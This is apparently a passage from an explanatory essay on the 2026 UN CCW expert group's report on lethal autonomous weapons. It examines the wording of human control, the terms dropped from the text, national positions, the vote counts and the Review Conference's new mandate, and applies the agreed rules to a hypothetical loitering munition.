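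Delegations also disagreed about how much of the list was compulsory. Canada did not think states were obliged to take every measure and wanted them to choose according to circumstances. The ICRC held that states need all the measures, even if the details vary. It pointed out that the list was already a minimum, since it set no maximum area or duration.

### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP article, put the number of countries at 128. The UN's disarmament office lists the group's report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

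In den Bosch presented it the following week to a committee preparing the Review Conference, where the CCW's members review the treaty every five years. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it specified how "such control and human judgment is exercised". Türkiye used the same word order on the evening of the adoption. The group therefore seems to have kept the chair's new phrase, in which "human" no longer directly qualifies "control". Human Rights Watch uses a more reassuring paraphrase, "human control and judgment". How much the order matters depends on the specification that follows. The version debated earlier in the week of the adoption attributed the control to human beings, whether they exercised it directly or indirectly.

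Human Rights Watch reports larger losses. The final text no longer refers to:

- ethical considerations;
- design and development;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- international law in general, since only the law of war remains.

It attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

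The chair's account is somewhat more favourable. He told the committee that the report still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and he described the legal standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict". This may be slightly wider than the law of war, but it is narrower than the standard in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), in which the UN General Assembly had affirmed that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. The difference would matter if a police force acquired these weapons, because human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

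Without the reference to ethics, the only reasons users must consider are legal ones. The law allows a commander to attack retreating soldiers who have not surrendered, but she may have a moral reason to let them go, for example if she expects a ceasefire within the hour. The December draft would have asked her to give such reasons due regard.

The four deleted technical terms name properties that help people check a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be verifiably responsive, which is hard to establish if it is neither predictable nor reliable. Explainability and traceability help people find out afterwards why a munition struck an ambulance. Some delegations had objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war and that states had no shared interpretation of them. That was a reason to define the terms, and the chair had tried to do so in a revised draft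 on 3 September.

A second United Nations transcript, from the meeting where he introduced that draft, shows two other changes. He had dropped a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would dilute existing duties. He had also changed the requirement that people understand a weapon to a requirement that they can understand it, because understanding is difficult to ensure. He mentioned the new requirement again when he presented the final report. This requirement shares the weakness of the tracing condition, which a commander can meet by having an accurate manual without ever opening it.

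Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. It added that the rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to act on its own within parameters that a human has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

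Türkiye's statement does not bind any other government, and the other delegations' silence does not mean they agreed. But it is difficult to refute, because the report is not a treaty and the group had no mandate to write one. If Türkiye is right, "control" requires only what the law of war already required. Governments would still have to settle what that law requires, including whether a user can complete the legal judgement at launch, on which the ICRC and Sari disagree.

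### The dispute about binding rules

Votes in the UN General Assembly suggest that most governments want to go further. According to Human Rights Watch, 152 countries voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2023, with 4 against and 11 abstaining. A year later, 166 voted for the second, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. Neither resolution opened treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch attributes this in 2024 to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes the 2025 resolution as asking the CCW's members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation".

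In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A News reports that 163 states backed it. The number is striking because the demand was stronger than in 2023 or 2024, although a committee vote is not directly comparable with a vote of the full Assembly.

Supporters hoped the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, would act on this. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its allies asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, but the effort failed.

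Early on Saturday 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will keep working on an instrument and in 2028 will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Its replacement was "develop" according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on a Swiss broadcaster, and "elaborate" according to Texas Public Radio. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

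Russia made the case against binding rules most fully in September. It argued that the law of war already applies to these weapons in full, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for extra restrictions on systems that may reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with that law, but wanted each state to decide what form the control takes. The United States also holds that existing law is enough, and both countries opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate.

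Some of these arguments deserve a serious answer. The law of war forbids an attack on an ambulance, whether a person or a machine identifies the target. A treaty written around today's machines might also prohibit a later one that spares more civilians than human soldiers do. The right amount of human involvement also depends on the situation, as many supporters of a treaty accept.

Supporters reply that general rules leave too much open. Austria fears that each country will develop its own interpretation, which would undermine the law they share. Similarly, if every state chose its own form of control, a government could call almost any arrangement human control, and others would have no agreed standard for criticising it. Supporters also worry about time, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

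The ICRC wants a treaty to add rules that the law of war doesn't contain. In its August working paper, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, and it fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons. It also proposed that other autonomous weapons be allowed to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The December draft's phrase "military objects" is looser, since a civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers.

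The restriction to tanks and radars seems easier to defend against the Russian argument than the ban on targeting people. The restriction would permit most present uses, including missile defence, and would rule out attacks in which a target's status is likely to change unnoticed. The ban on targeting people would apply even if a future weapon distinguished fighters from civilians better than soldiers can. Anyone who supports the ban even in that case must rely on the dignity argument, the danger of misuse, or doubt that anyone could prove the weapon was better.

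The CCW decides by consensus, so a strong treaty is unlikely there as long as Russia or the United States objects. Stop Killer Robots, which counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, has suggested the General Assembly as another forum. No single country could block a treaty there, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could decline to join it.

### The agreed words and the loitering munition

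The official language requires more than causal control. Under the December draft, it would be unacceptable for an operator to fire whenever a light comes on, since no human would have assessed whether the attack is lawful. The September report's requirement of human judgement also suggests that causal control is not enough.

The commander with the loitering munition would probably satisfy the December draft. She has considered the law, set an area and a two-hour limit, chosen armoured vehicles as the target and kept the power to abort. The draft would also require her superiors to have tested the munition and trained her to use it. Its rule on deactivation would allow her army to replace the abort switch with a timer.

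She might even be allowed to launch a munition that cannot recognise surrender. The draft forbids this only if she cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires, and her army might decide that surrender on that road is too unlikely to matter. The tracking condition is stricter because it also covers what would happen if the soldiers did surrender. The system meets this condition only if the munition would turn away or she would learn of the white sheet in time to abort.

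The official texts come closest to the tracing condition because they cover the chain of command, training and human accountability. But a government could follow the December draft's accountability provisions and still make the supervisor with four seconds answer for every aircraft her gun shoots down. The rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose about authority and ability would forbid this.
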